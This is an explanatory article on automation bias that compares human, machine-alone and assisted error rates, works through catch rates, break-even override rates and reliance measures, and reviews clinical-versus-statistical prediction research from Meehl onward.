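# Automation bias and the comparison of human and algorithmic error rates

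## What automation bias is and which error rates are compared

Automation bias is the tendency of people who work with a machine to use its output in place of their own checking, so that they adopt its errors. For example, a junior doctor enters a patient's medicines into a hospital's electronic prescribing software, which flags one of them as dangerous for this patient. She can remove the medicine, or type a reason and prescribe it anyway, and she can open a standard drug handbook with one click. Heeding a correct alert helps to prevent an injury, but if the alert is wrong and she heeds it without opening the handbook, the patient goes without a medicine he needs.

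Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, had 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree use a simulated electronic prescribing system. Each of nine patient scenarios contained one medicine that was plainly unsafe for that patient. The software flagged that medicine in some scenarios, missed it and flagged a safe one in others, and gave no alerts in the rest. The researchers told the students that alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check the handbook. The students missed the unsafe medicine in 49.1% of scenarios without alerts, 8.3% when the software flagged it, and 77.8% when the software flagged a safe medicine instead. They withheld a safe medicine in 7.4% of scenarios without alerts and in 64.3% when a false alert advised against it.

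### Following a machine too readily, and too little

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka coined the term "automation bias" in 1996. They defined it as using "automated cues as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (a heuristic is a mental short cut). Policy writers often use the term more loosely. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines it as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, without requiring that the person failed to check other information. The difference matters for people who check and still go wrong. Lyell and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which some participants looked at all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice.

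Skitka distinguishes two errors that automation bias produces in *Automation*, her final report to NASA's Ames Research Center. A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong advice, either without verifying it or despite contrary evidence, as when a student withholds a safe medicine because of a false alert. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when the student prescribes an unsafe medicine because no alert appeared.

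Automation complacency is monitoring a machine too little because it is usually right. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Complacency differs from an omission error, which is a missed problem, because a crew can be complacent without making any error while the equipment works. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping phenomena in which attention is central, and reports that automation bias occurs in experts as well as novices.

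The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when one would accept the same or worse advice from a person. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, illustrate it with a driver in traffic who shrugs off the mistake when she leaves her usual route on a hunch and arrives late, but may stop using her GPS if it makes the same mistake.

Engineers and psychologists who study automation have an older pair of terms. In a 1997 article, Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and its neglect or underuse "disuse". Lee and See's example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit. Disuse is broader than algorithm aversion because it includes people who ignore all advice, from humans or machines, without any special dislike of machines.

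Recent research on AI mostly uses the terms over-reliance, which is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance, which is rejecting right advice. These resemble misuse and disuse, but over-reliance is not always misuse. Suppose a machine is right in 95 cases out of 100, a person alone is right in 70, and the person can't tell which five of the machine's answers are wrong. The person's best available policy is to accept every answer, even though each of the five resulting errors counts as over-reliance. *A Framework of Automation Use*, a US Army report by Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), defines misuse as relying on an aid when ignoring it would bring larger gains or smaller losses, so the person in this example has not misused the machine.

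Their own measurements, however, are made case by case. Misuse is the probability that the person errs when the aid is wrong, and disuse is the probability that the person errs when the aid is right. In an experiment where students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs, the estimates were .27 for misuse and .13 for disuse. The weakness of the misuse estimate is that it includes photographs on which the student would have erred without an aid.

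Researchers still disagree about how to treat such cases. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 papers on human decisions with AI advice. Ten of them count every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, even when the person had already reached the same wrong answer. Another ten exclude cases in which the person and the machine agreed from the start, and measure whether people who began with the right answer gave it up. This second method requires recording the person's answer before the advice appears, as 20 of the 22 papers do. But answering first is also a form of cognitive forcing, a procedure that makes people think before they can rely on the machine, so measuring deference this way may also reduce it.

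### Three accuracies

Whether deferring to the machine was a mistake depends on what the person and the machine would each have done alone. Unaided accuracy is the share of cases that the person decides correctly alone, machine-alone accuracy is the same share for the machine, and assisted accuracy is the share that the person decides correctly after seeing the machine's output. In the invented figures below, doctors at all four hospitals reach the same assisted accuracy.

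| Hospital | Unaided | Machine alone | Assisted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 90% | 80% | The machine helped, and more deference would have helped further |
| B | 90% | 70% | 80% | Deference did harm |
| C | 70% | 75% | 80% | The machine helped, and so did the doctors' overrides |
| D | 85% | 90% | 80% | Ignoring the machine or always obeying it would have been better |

These hospitals look identical in a study that reports only assisted accuracy. If the study also reports unaided accuracy, A and C still look identical, because doctors at both rise from 70% to 80%. At A, though, the doctors would have scored 90% by accepting every recommendation, so their overrides lowered accuracy by ten percentage points, while overrides at C raised it by five. If the study reports machine-alone accuracy instead of unaided accuracy, A and D look identical, although the machine raised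 the doctors' accuracy by ten points at A and lowered it by five at D. Only hospital C shows complementarity, which means that the doctors and the machine are more accurate together than either is alone.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) build their statistical method around this three-way comparison in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, and the meta-analysis *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) also compares assisted performance with both baselines. Many experiments don't make the full comparison. Among the papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, many measured the accuracy of the final decision (16 of 22), and some also counted how often people agreed with the AI or switched to its answer. Agreement alone doesn't show whether people can tell right advice from wrong, since they may agree with both equally often.

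All three accuracies are averages, so they don't show the bad advice that doctors at hospital C surely accepted in some cases. To see it, one needs the catch rate (the share of the machine's errors where the final decision is still right) and the wrongful override rate (the share of its correct outputs where the final decision is still wrong).

In the prescribing experiment, Lyell and colleagues decided in advance when the software would be right, so we cannot tell from their figures whether students would do better with a real system. That depends on how often the real system fails. If students treated a mixed system just as they treated the separate versions, they would miss fewer unsafe medicines with the software than without it as long as it failed in fewer than about 59% of scenarios. That threshold is probably too high, because people who saw a system fail that often would presumably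 change how they used it. Correct software hardly changed how often students wrongly withheld safe medicines (5.3% of scenarios against 7.4% without alerts, a difference that was not statistically significant), so for that error there is almost no benefit to offset the harm from false alerts.

### False alarms, misses and base rates

Accuracy also hides the kind of error. A false positive is a flag on a case that has nothing wrong with it, and a false negative is a failure to flag a case that does. The base rate is the share of cases that really have the problem. Take 1,000 patients of whom 100 are ill, a base rate of 10%, and let a doctor and a machine each sort them:

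| | Doctor | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients found | 60 | 95 |
| Ill patients missed (false negatives) | 40 | 5 |
| Healthy patients flagged (false positives) | 10 | 45 |
| All errors | 50 | 50 |

The doctor and the machine are both 95% accurate, but the doctor misses eight times as many ill patients, and the machine sends more than four times as many healthy people for needless tests. Which is better depends on how serious each error is, and accuracy gives both errors equal weight. Dzindolet and colleagues could tell their students that overlooking a soldier and seeing one who wasn't there were equally serious, an option hospitals and courts rarely have.

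The tie also depends on the base rate. Suppose the same doctor and machine examine 10,000 people, of whom only 1% are ill, and each keeps the same rate of misses among the ill and of false alarms among the healthy. The doctor now makes 150 errors (98.5% accuracy) and the machine makes 500 (95%). Someone who declared everybody healthy would be more accurate than either, at 99%, but would miss all 100 people who are ill.

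When a condition is rare, a larger share of the machine's flags are false, and the people who receive them may start to ignore them. In the 10% population, 95 of the machine's 140 flags are correct, about two in three. In the 1% population, 95 of 590 are correct, fewer than one in six. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, which they attribute to designers setting the trade-off between false alarms and misses without considering the base rate. A nurse who ignores a device because most of its alarms are false may be acting sensibly, but she will still miss the patients whose alarms are true.

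### What counts as the right answer

Every error rate depends on a reference answer, and fields establish these answers in different ways. In some laboratory tasks, researchers set the answer themselves, for example by choosing whether a photograph contains a soldier. Medical researchers often rely on expert judgement. A panel of four hospital doctors, a pharmacology registrar and two pharmacists advised Lyell and colleagues on their scenarios, and a consultant physician reviewed the scenarios independently. The researchers chose medicines that were unambiguously wrong or unambiguously safe. This makes the reference answers dependable but leaves out the doubtful prescriptions on which a doctor might most want help.

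Forecasts can only be scored against a later outcome, and someone has to choose that outcome. Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to predict how well business students would do, and defined success as an equal weighting of grades, classmates' respect, the prestige of the first employer and job success two years after graduation. Participants knew this definition. An admissions officer who cared about something else would score badly against it even if their judgments were accurate by their own standard.

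Court data also have the problem of selective labels, meaning that the outcome is known only for cases that a human decision let through. Ben-Michael and colleagues studied judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, who either release an arrested person on a signature or demand cash bail. If the judge demands cash, nobody learns what that person would have done after release on a signature, so nobody can count how often judges demand cash needlessly.

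The researchers got round this by choosing at random the cases in which the judge saw an algorithm's recommendation. Randomisation makes the share of people who would behave well if released without bail the same in both groups of cases, apart from chance. The records show what share of each group the judge released without bail and then behaved well. If that share is two percentage points higher in one group, the share of needless bail decisions there must be two points lower. The data therefore give the difference between the judge's error rates with and without the recommendation, although neither rate is known by itself. The argument also requires that seeing the recommendation affects the outcome only through the judge's decision. The algorithm alone decided no cases, so the method gives only upper and lower limits on how its errors compare with the judge's.

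Random mistakes in an answer key make deciders look closer in accuracy than they are. On yes-or-no questions, if a share *e* of the key's answers are wrong, a decider whose true accuracy is *a* will score *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*, so the gap between any two deciders is multiplied by 1 − 2*e*. If 10% of the key's answers are wrong, true accuracies of 90% and 80% are measured as 82% and 74%.

Mistakes in the answer key are worse when the human or the machine shares them, because they can reverse the ranking. Suppose a panel mislabels 10 scans out of 100, and a machine trained on the panel's labels repeats those 10 mistakes and makes 5 of its own. Its true accuracy is 85%, but it scores 95% against the panel. A radiologist who reads all 100 scans correctly scores 90%. If she had seen the machine's output and overruled it on the 10 mislabelled scans, the study would have counted those correct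 decisions as 10 cases of under-reliance.

### Two research traditions

Research on automation bias began in aviation. The industry had automated flight largely because investigators blamed so many accidents on human error. In the 1990s, Skitka's group in Chicago, working with Mosier at NASA Ames, ran experiments with students and professional pilots to test whether the new aids were creating new errors. Accidents made the question urgent, and Dzindolet and colleagues open their report with one, the crash of an American Airlines flight near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995. The crew had picked the first beacon on the flight computer's list, which was the wrong one, near Bogotá and behind them. Researchers in this tradition tend to regard the person's independent check as a safeguard and ask what weakens it.

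Research on statistical prediction began with the suspicion that people predict less accurately than formulas. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared expert forecasts with those of simple formulas in 20 studies and favoured the formulas. Later researchers have mostly studied how large that advantage is and, like Dietvorst and colleagues, why people so often decline to use the better forecast. Researchers in this field treat a human override as a likely source of error until someone shows otherwise.

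## When a human reviewer lowers or raises a machine's error rate

A person who reviews a machine's output can correct its errors, but can also spoil answers that were right. One formula weighs the two against each other. Let *a* be machine-alone accuracy, *c* the catch rate and *w* the wrongful override rate. The machine is right in a share *a* of cases, and the reviewer leaves a share 1 − *w* of those right. It is wrong in the other 1 − *a*, and the reviewer puts a share *c* of those right. Therefore

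assisted accuracy = *a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

and the reviewer improves on the machine only if (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *aw*.

Suppose the machine is 95% accurate, and the reviewer catches half of its errors but wrongly overrides 5% of its correct answers. In 10,000 cases, the machine makes 500 errors, and the reviewer corrects 250 of them. The reviewer also wrongly overrides 475 of the 9,500 correct answers. This leaves 725 errors, 225 more than the machine makes alone, and lowers accuracy to 92.75%.

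### The break-even override rate

Setting the two sides equal gives the highest wrongful override rate at which the reviewer does no harm, *w* = (1 − *a*)*c*/*a*. This limit falls quickly as the machine becomes more accurate.

| Machine-alone accuracy | Break-even *w* if the reviewer catches half the errors | Break-even *w* if the reviewer catches every error |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 21.4% | 42.9% |
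| 90% | 5.6% | 11.1% |
| 95% | 2.6% | 5.3% |
| 99% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

With a 99% accurate machine, someone who catches half the errors can afford to spoil only about one correct answer in 200.

The term *w* is easy to overlook. Zanardelli (2025), in *The human-machine paradox*, writes that managers widely assume that adding a human is a "safe harbor" against the risks of full automation. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) deliberately assumes that reviewers are always right, to focus on the effects of the review budget and the machine's scores. A reviewer who catches even one error lowers the error rate if *w* is zero, but whether review helps at any higher *w* depends on the numbers.

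If a manager knows a machine's error rate, how often a reviewer overrides the machine can sometimes be enough to show that she is lowering accuracy, without scoring her decisions. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) divide final accuracy on yes/no questions into correct advice that the person followed and wrong advice that the person overrode. They prove that a reviewer must lower accuracy if the share of outputs she overrides is more than twice the machine's error rate, however well she chooses her cases. If the machine is 95% accurate, the limit is 10% of outputs, since at most half of those overrides can be corrections. They also show that a reviewer who can't tell good advice from bad never beats the machine on average. If she overrides one output in ten at random, accuracy drops from 95% to 86%.

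When a question has more than two possible answers, a reviewer may notice an error but replace it with another wrong answer. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) counts rescues (wrong answers made right) and regressions (right answers made wrong). The change in accuracy is rescues minus regressions, divided by the number of cases. Replacing one wrong answer with another counts as neither, so a reviewer's catch rate can be much lower than the rate at which she notices errors.

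### Whom to believe in a disagreement

So far *c* and *w* have been given. To see what they should be, take a person who answers a yes/no question alone, then sees the machine's answer and finds that it differs. Let *h* be her unaided accuracy, and suppose for now that her errors and the machine's are independent. The machine is right and she is wrong with probability *a*(1 − *h*), and the reverse happens with probability *h*(1 − *a*). Given that they disagree, the machine is right with probability

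*a*(1 − *h*) / [*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)]

With *a* = 0.95 and *h* = 0.80, this is 0.19/0.23, or about 83%. If she knows nothing else about the case, she should defer whenever *a* is greater than *h*.

In 100 such cases she and the machine disagree 23 times. If she always defers, she gives up a right answer in 4 and a wrong one in 19, and her accuracy rises from 80% to 95%. But her catch rate is now zero, so every wrong alert becomes a commission error and every problem the machine misses becomes an omission error. An investigator who saw only the 4 cases in which she gave up a right answer, and none of the 19 in which deferring corrected her mistake, would find a competent person who abandoned her correct judgement because a machine contradicted it.

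### Relaxing the assumptions

People and machines often find the same cases hard, which makes their errors correlated. If the errors of the person and machine above were independent, both would be wrong in 1 case out of 100. Suppose instead that both are wrong in 3, with their individual accuracies unchanged. They now disagree in 19 cases, and the machine is right in 17 of them (89%), which strengthens the argument for deferring to it when they disagree. Agreement is less reassuring, because the shared answer is wrong 3.7% of the time instead of 1.3%. The person can also correct at most 2 of the machine's 5 errors, down from 4.

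Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured the overlap between human and AI errors on 3,957 questions like those that arise in overseeing AI, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe. Committees of three online workers were right on 62.5% of the questions, and the AI model Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%. If their errors had been independent, the committees would have been right and Sonnet wrong on about 22% of the questions. The actual figure was 12.7%.

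Showing people the advice before they answer may increase the overlap between their errors and the machine's. On questions that Sonnet alone got wrong, the workers' accuracy was 20.6% when they saw three candidate answers from Sonnet and 36.7% when they had no help. Their overall accuracy hardly changed. Shi and colleagues caution that this comparison is observational. If the help did cause the drop, people's unaided accuracy overstates how many of the machine's errors they will catch after seeing its advice.

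A reviewer who is less accurate than the machine on average may still be more accurate on cases she can recognise. Suppose she is sure of half her answers and gets 98% of those right, but gets only 62% of the rest right, for an average of 80%. The machine is 95% accurate in both halves. If she keeps her own answer when she is sure and takes the machine's when she isn't, assisted accuracy is 96.5%. She corrects 49% of the machine's errors, about as many as the reviewer in the first example, but makes 1% of its correct answers wrong instead of 5%.

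The policy works only if her confidence is a good guide to her accuracy. If she is right in only 90% of the cases where she feels sure, and in 70% of the others, the policy is 92.5% accurate, and she would do better to always accept the machine's answer.

A doctor may know something the machine doesn't, such as an allergy that a patient mentions but that isn't in his record. The machine's 95% accuracy is an average over patients, most of whom have no such allergy, so it is a poor guide to his case, and the doctor should overrule advice that she would normally accept. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who has private information, receives a recommendation and may combine the two imperfectly. In this model, the benefit of the AI depends partly on how much it adds to what the person already knows, which can't be read from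 its accuracy. A very accurate machine that uses the same notes as the doctor may add little. The paper's subtitle mentions correlation neglect, the mistake of treating two opinions as independent when they rest on the same evidence.

**Unequal harms.** Suppose half of the patients are ill, the doctor and the machine make independent errors, and each is as likely to err on an ill patient as on a healthy one. If the machine finds nothing but the doctor suspects illness, the chance that the patient is ill is about 17%. She should still order a test if missing an illness does more than about five times as much harm as testing someone needlessly. If the machine flags an illness that she doesn't suspect, she should defer to it. This policy lowers accuracy from the machine's 95% to 87.5%, and about 83% of her overrides are wrong, but it does less harm overall than always following the machine.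 A study that counted only correct decisions would report the policy as severe under-reliance.

### Rational deference and automation bias

The disagreement rule is for choosing between two existing answers, but people can often look for more evidence. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule for when such a review is worthwhile. Let *q* be the probability that the machine's output is right, *r* the probability that an error remains after review, *k* the cost of the review and *L* the loss from an error. Accepting the output costs (1 − *q*)*L* on average and reviewing it costs *k* + *rL*, so review is better only if *q* is less than 1 − *r* − *k*/*L*.

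The junior doctor described earlier can open a drug handbook with one click. If alerts are right 95% of the time and decisions made with the handbook are wrong 1% of the time, she should look the medicine up as long as the time this takes does less than 4% as much harm as a wrong decision. A minute's reading almost certainly meets that condition, so skipping it is automation bias. If alerts were right 99.5% of the time, relying on the handbook would produce more errors than relying on the alert, and she would be right to skip the handbook even if reading it took no time.

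A reviewer who accepts every alert catches no errors and overrules no correct alerts, whether she is biased or deferring rationally. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs to know how much time and effort checking would have taken and how accurate it would have been. It also helps to know whether people check more when the machine is less reliable or the stakes are higher.

People may also defer to a machine for reasons that would be sensible if their beliefs about it were true. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tests the effect of a false belief on an AI reviewer that could look up the figures in drafts of company accounts. When the true error rate was 30% but the experimenters told the reviewer it was 3%, it made 7.2 fewer lookups on average, and the rate of escaped errors rose from 0% to 22.5%. A wrong belief about reliability is therefore enough to let errors through, even for a reviewer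 that cannot get bored, though the result doesn't show how people would behave. In the same paper, skipping the check made little difference when the error rate was 5%, because a full check took 27 minutes and skipping it lost an expected 30 minutes.

### Why catch rates may fall as machines improve

The break-even table holds the catch rate fixed while the machine improves, but in practice the catch rate may fall, partly because errors become rarer. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, and infers that very accurate output can become harder to verify. A reviewer also sees only one error in 100 cases from a 99% accurate machine, compared with one in 20 from a 95% accurate machine, and so has less chance to learn what its errors look like. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that over time overseers may lose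 the skills and knowledge they need to judge the output at all.

Reviewers also have less reason to check a more accurate machine. Suppose an employer pays a bonus for every correct final decision, and a careful check catches half of the machine's errors and introduces none. If the machine is 95% accurate, checking raises the chance of earning the bonus by 2.5 percentage points, so the bonus must be worth at least 40 times the effort of a check to make checking worthwhile. If the machine is 99% accurate, the bonus must be worth at least 200 times the effort, and the employer would pay it on 99% of decisions even if the reviewer accepted every output unchecked.

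Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary partly generated by AI. They conclude that an organisation may rationally drop the reviewer, or prefer a less reliable machine that keeps her engaged. A machine with predictable weaknesses would be cheaper to oversee, because the reviewer could focus on the cases where it tends to fail.

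There is some experimental evidence that effort does fall. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters assessed résumés with AI of different quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé, followed its recommendations blindly and did not improve with practice. Those with the worse AI, which was 75% accurate, stayed more alert and improved their own skills.

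The error rate can fall even when a reviewer catches a smaller share of the machine's errors. Suppose she wrongly overrides 1% of correct answers. If she catches half the errors of a 95% accurate machine, assisted accuracy is 96.55%. If the machine improves to 99% and she stops catching errors, assisted accuracy is 98.01%. Her review now makes the results slightly worse than the machine's alone, but the assisted error rate has fallen by about 40%. The total number of errors may still grow if people use the better machine on more cases. In *Flow-by-Flow*'s example, AI triples the applications to a review agency while better screening halves its error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half.

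### What the measures of reliance hide

Researchers have several ways of measuring how far people rely on a machine, and none of them alone shows whether the reliance is sensible.

| Measure | What it counts | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Final decisions that match the machine's | Whether the machine was right, and whether the person would have given that answer anyway |
| Switching | Changes to the machine's answer, as a share of initial disagreements | Whether the machine was right |
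| Weight of advice | How far a numerical estimate moves towards the machine's, as a share of the distance between them | Whether moving brought the estimate closer to the truth |
| Reliance on correct advice | Changes from a wrong first answer to the machine's right one, as a share of the chances to make them | How often such chances arise |
| Self-reliance against wrong advice | Right first answers that the person kept, as a share of those the machine contradicted | How often the machine contradicts a right answer |

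Weight of advice measures how far someone moves a numerical estimate toward the advice they receive. Someone who first estimates 40, sees advice of 60 and settles on 55 has moved 15 of the 20 units, which is a weight of 0.75. An average weight of 0.5 might mean that everyone moved halfway, or that half the people adopted the advice and half ignored it.

The last two measures are more informative because they depend on whether the advice was correct, but they can still mislead when one kind of disagreement is much more common. In the earlier example of 100 cases with independent errors, the machine is right in 19 disagreements and the person in 4. Someone who accepts 90% of the correct advice and resists 40% of the wrong advice is 94.7% accurate. If the two percentages are swapped, accuracy falls to 87.2%, although the average of the two measures is still 65%.

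Studies also tend to measure over-reliance more often than under-reliance. Of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured over-reliance and only 8 measured under-reliance. In its simplest form, over-reliance is one minus the catch rate, so it can't show whether the reviewer helps unless the wrongful override rate is also known. In a yes/no task with fixed advice, "appropriate reliance" is the same number as assisted accuracy, as *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) acknowledges, even though the term suggests a measure of judgement.

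Any measure that records only whether people accepted or rejected a machine's advice also misses partial influence. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) arranged treatments on a grid by the amount of fluid and of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). With one version of the advice, clinicians distinguished good from poor advice partly by choosing a treatment next to one the AI had mentioned, which helped preserve the quality of their decisions. An accept-or-reject measure would have recorded those choices as rejections.

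### Misplaced reliance and poor discrimination

The usual definitions of over-reliance and under-reliance can lead researchers to recommend the wrong change. Suppose a reviewer catches 20% of a 95% accurate machine's errors and wrongly overrides 3% of its correct answers. In 100 cases she makes 6.85 errors on average, 4 of them from accepting the machine's wrong answers. Because most of her errors count as over-reliance, a researcher might tell her to trust the machine less, even though she would make only 5 errors if she trusted it completely.

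To resolve this contradiction, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance as the probability of taking the machine's answer when it differs from the person's own. They compare people with an ideal chooser, who sees both answers and the details of the case and picks the answer more likely to be right. A second ideal chooser accepts the machine's answer exactly as often as the real person did, but in the best cases for doing so. The gap between the two ideal choosers is reliance loss, which comes from deferring too often or too rarely. The gap between the second chooser and the real person is discrimination loss, which comes from deferring in the wrong cases.

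In a hypothetical example, a human reviewer and a machine disagree on 100 cases. The details suggest that the machine is 90% likely to be right in each of 60 cases and 30% likely to be right in each of the other 40.

| Who chooses | Machine's answer accepted | Expected right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal chooser | 60 (all strong cases) | 82 |
| Ideal chooser held to 70 acceptances | 70 (all strong cases, 10 weak ones) | 78 |
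| Real person | 70 (45 strong cases, 25 weak ones) | 60 |
| Someone who always accepts | 100 | 66 |

The person accepts 70 answers when the ideal is 60. This over-reliance loses her only 4 right answers, whereas accepting the wrong ones loses her 18. If she accepted only 60 without choosing any better, her score would fall to about 56. To compare experiments, Guo and colleagues also divide both losses by the ideal chooser's advantage over the better single source (here 82 minus 66).

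Guo and colleagues applied the method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI of similar accuracy. Participants did better with the AI's help than people or the AI did alone, but they relied on the AI too much, and Bansal's group suspected that this was why explanations hadn't helped. Guo and colleagues found that over-reliance lowered participants' performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from accepting the AI's answer on the wrong questions, so they suggest designing explanations that help people recognise where the AI is likely to fail, instead of adjusting their overall trust in it.

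In a second experiment, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than they were that even the ideal chooser barely improved on it, so training people in when to trust the AI could not have produced much complementarity.

The size of both losses depends on how well the ideal chooser could perform. Guo and colleagues mainly estimated this by fitting the chooser to the outcomes of the same experiment, which gives it the benefit of hindsight and so tends to exaggerate people's losses. They repeated the analysis with a coarser method that tends to understate them and reached the same conclusions.

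## People against formulas and models on the same cases

Whether a person should defer to a machine depends largely on which is more accurate, and the most direct test is to have both judge the same cases separately. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 people paroled from Illinois prisons. He listed 21 facts about each person, such as type of crime, age and number of earlier offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists made their own forecasts. They were slightly better than his count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, call this the earliest such comparison they know of.

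These studies compare two ways of combining facts. The formula often relies on human observation, and a clinician's impression can be one of the facts it combines. In 1941 Wittman published a scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock treatment. It combined 30 ratings from patients' histories and psychiatric examinations, some of them as subjective as whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. Across 343 patients, the scale predicted the right one of five outcomes about 81% of the time, compared with about 45% for the hospital's psychiatrists. Grove and Meehl suspect that the staff's forecasts influenced their later ratings of the outcomes, which would have raised the psychiatrists' measured accuracy.

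By 1954, when Meehl published his review, there were about 20 such studies. The formula did at least as well as the clinicians in all of them, if one disputed study is counted as a tie. Meehl had scored that study for the clinicians, but someone later found a statistical error in it.

### How the later reviews chose and scored their studies

For the largest review, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues searched for studies in English, from the 1920s onwards, that predicted human behaviour or health-related matters such as diagnoses. The studies had to report results for both human judgement and a mechanical procedure, meaning one that always gives the same output for the same data. Such a procedure can be anything from a regression equation to a single cut-off on one measurement.

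They found 136 studies containing 617 comparisons. They excluded studies in which the people and the formula judged different individuals, and those in which clinicians could skip hard cases but the formula could not. They included studies in which clinicians had more information than the formula, as they did in most of the studies. The formula never had more information than the clinicians, so any such unfairness favoured the clinicians.

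To compare such different studies, the reviewers converted all the accuracy figures to a common scale and used the median difference within each study as that study's result. They counted a difference of at least 0.1 as a clear win. On this scale, 0.1 is the gap between hit rates of 50% and 60%, or between about 90% and 95%. Formulas won 64 studies (47%), clinicians won 8 (6%), and the other 64 were ties. In other analyses of the same studies, the formulas' share was as low as 33% and the clinicians' as high as 16%. On average, formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians.

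Nearly half the studies were ties, which Grove and Meehl count in the formulas' favor because formulas cost less. Meehl estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as paying a supervised clerk to apply a formula. But formulas are not always cheaper. In the mid-1990s a commercial service charged about $30 to interpret a personality test by computer, while a clinician earning $30 an hour could interpret one in 10 to 40 minutes, or $5 to $20 of paid time.

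The reviewers found no kind of prediction at which clinicians do better than formulas, although they had hoped to find one. The eight studies in which clinicians did better had nothing obvious in common. Training and experience made little difference to how clinicians compared with formulas. Clinicians did worse relative to formulas when they had interview data, although one might expect interviews to help them notice information that a formula leaves out.

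Grove and Meehl were not neutral. Meehl had been arguing this case for four decades, and in their article they accuse most of their critics of confused reasoning. Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues (2006) looked at mental health practitioners alone in *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*. They collected 67 studies from 56 years of research and also found statistical methods somewhat more accurate. In the most rigorous studies, which supplied 48 of their 92 comparisons, the advantage was 13%. The two reviews probably share many studies, so they are not independent confirmations.

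They also disagree about how general the result is. Grove and colleagues report that the formulas' advantage held regardless of the task, the type of judge or the data. Ægisdóttir and colleagues found that it varied with the type of prediction, the setting, the type of formula and the amount of information available, and they advise counselling psychologists on when they can rely on their own judgement.

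### Why simple formulas do well

Grove and Meehl's explanation is that people don't give facts the best weights and don't apply their own weights consistently. Inconsistency alone can make a formula that imitates a person more accurate than the person.

Suppose a teacher forecasts exam marks from two earlier tests, and each exam mark equals their average. She always gives Test A 70% of the weight and Test B 30%. She also forecasts 8 marks too low on some days and 8 marks too high on others.

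| Student | Test A | Test B | Exam mark | Her usual weights give | Her actual forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 60 | 70 | 74 | 66 (harsh day) |
| 2 | 60 | 80 | 70 | 66 | 58 (harsh day) |
| 3 | 70 | 50 | 60 | 64 | 72 (generous day) |
| 4 | 50 | 70 | 60 | 56 | 64 (generous day) |

Her forecasts are wrong by 8 marks on average. A statistician could recover her usual weights by fitting an equation to several hundred of her past forecasts, because her harsh and generous days would cancel out. The equation would keep her wrong weights and would be fitted without any exam results, yet it would be wrong by only 4 marks. Her average squared error is 80, of which 16 comes from her weights and 64 from her moods.

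Researchers call this variation within one judge noise, and they also use the term for variation between judges. If a colleague gives Test A 30% and Test B 70%, he forecasts 66 for the first student on an ordinary day and she forecasts 74, so the forecast depends on who makes it. The average of the two teachers' usual forecasts is right for all four students because their weights err in opposite directions. If both gave Test A too much weight, averaging would not remove that error. A formula has neither form of noise, though its weights can be wrong.

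In 1970, Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who had judged from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted an equation to each clinician's ratings, and every equation agreed with the psychiatric diagnoses more often than the clinician it imitated. The gain was small, but by 1981 researchers had replicated it in 15 studies. Dawes and Corrigan found that equations with randomly chosen weights do as well as those with weights copied from a clinician. This suggests that most of the gain comes from consistency and little from the clinician's choice of weights.

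Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, use an equation that shows when a judge will lose to her own model. In simplified notation it is

*r* = *GPS* + *C* √(1 − *P*²) √(1 − *S*²)

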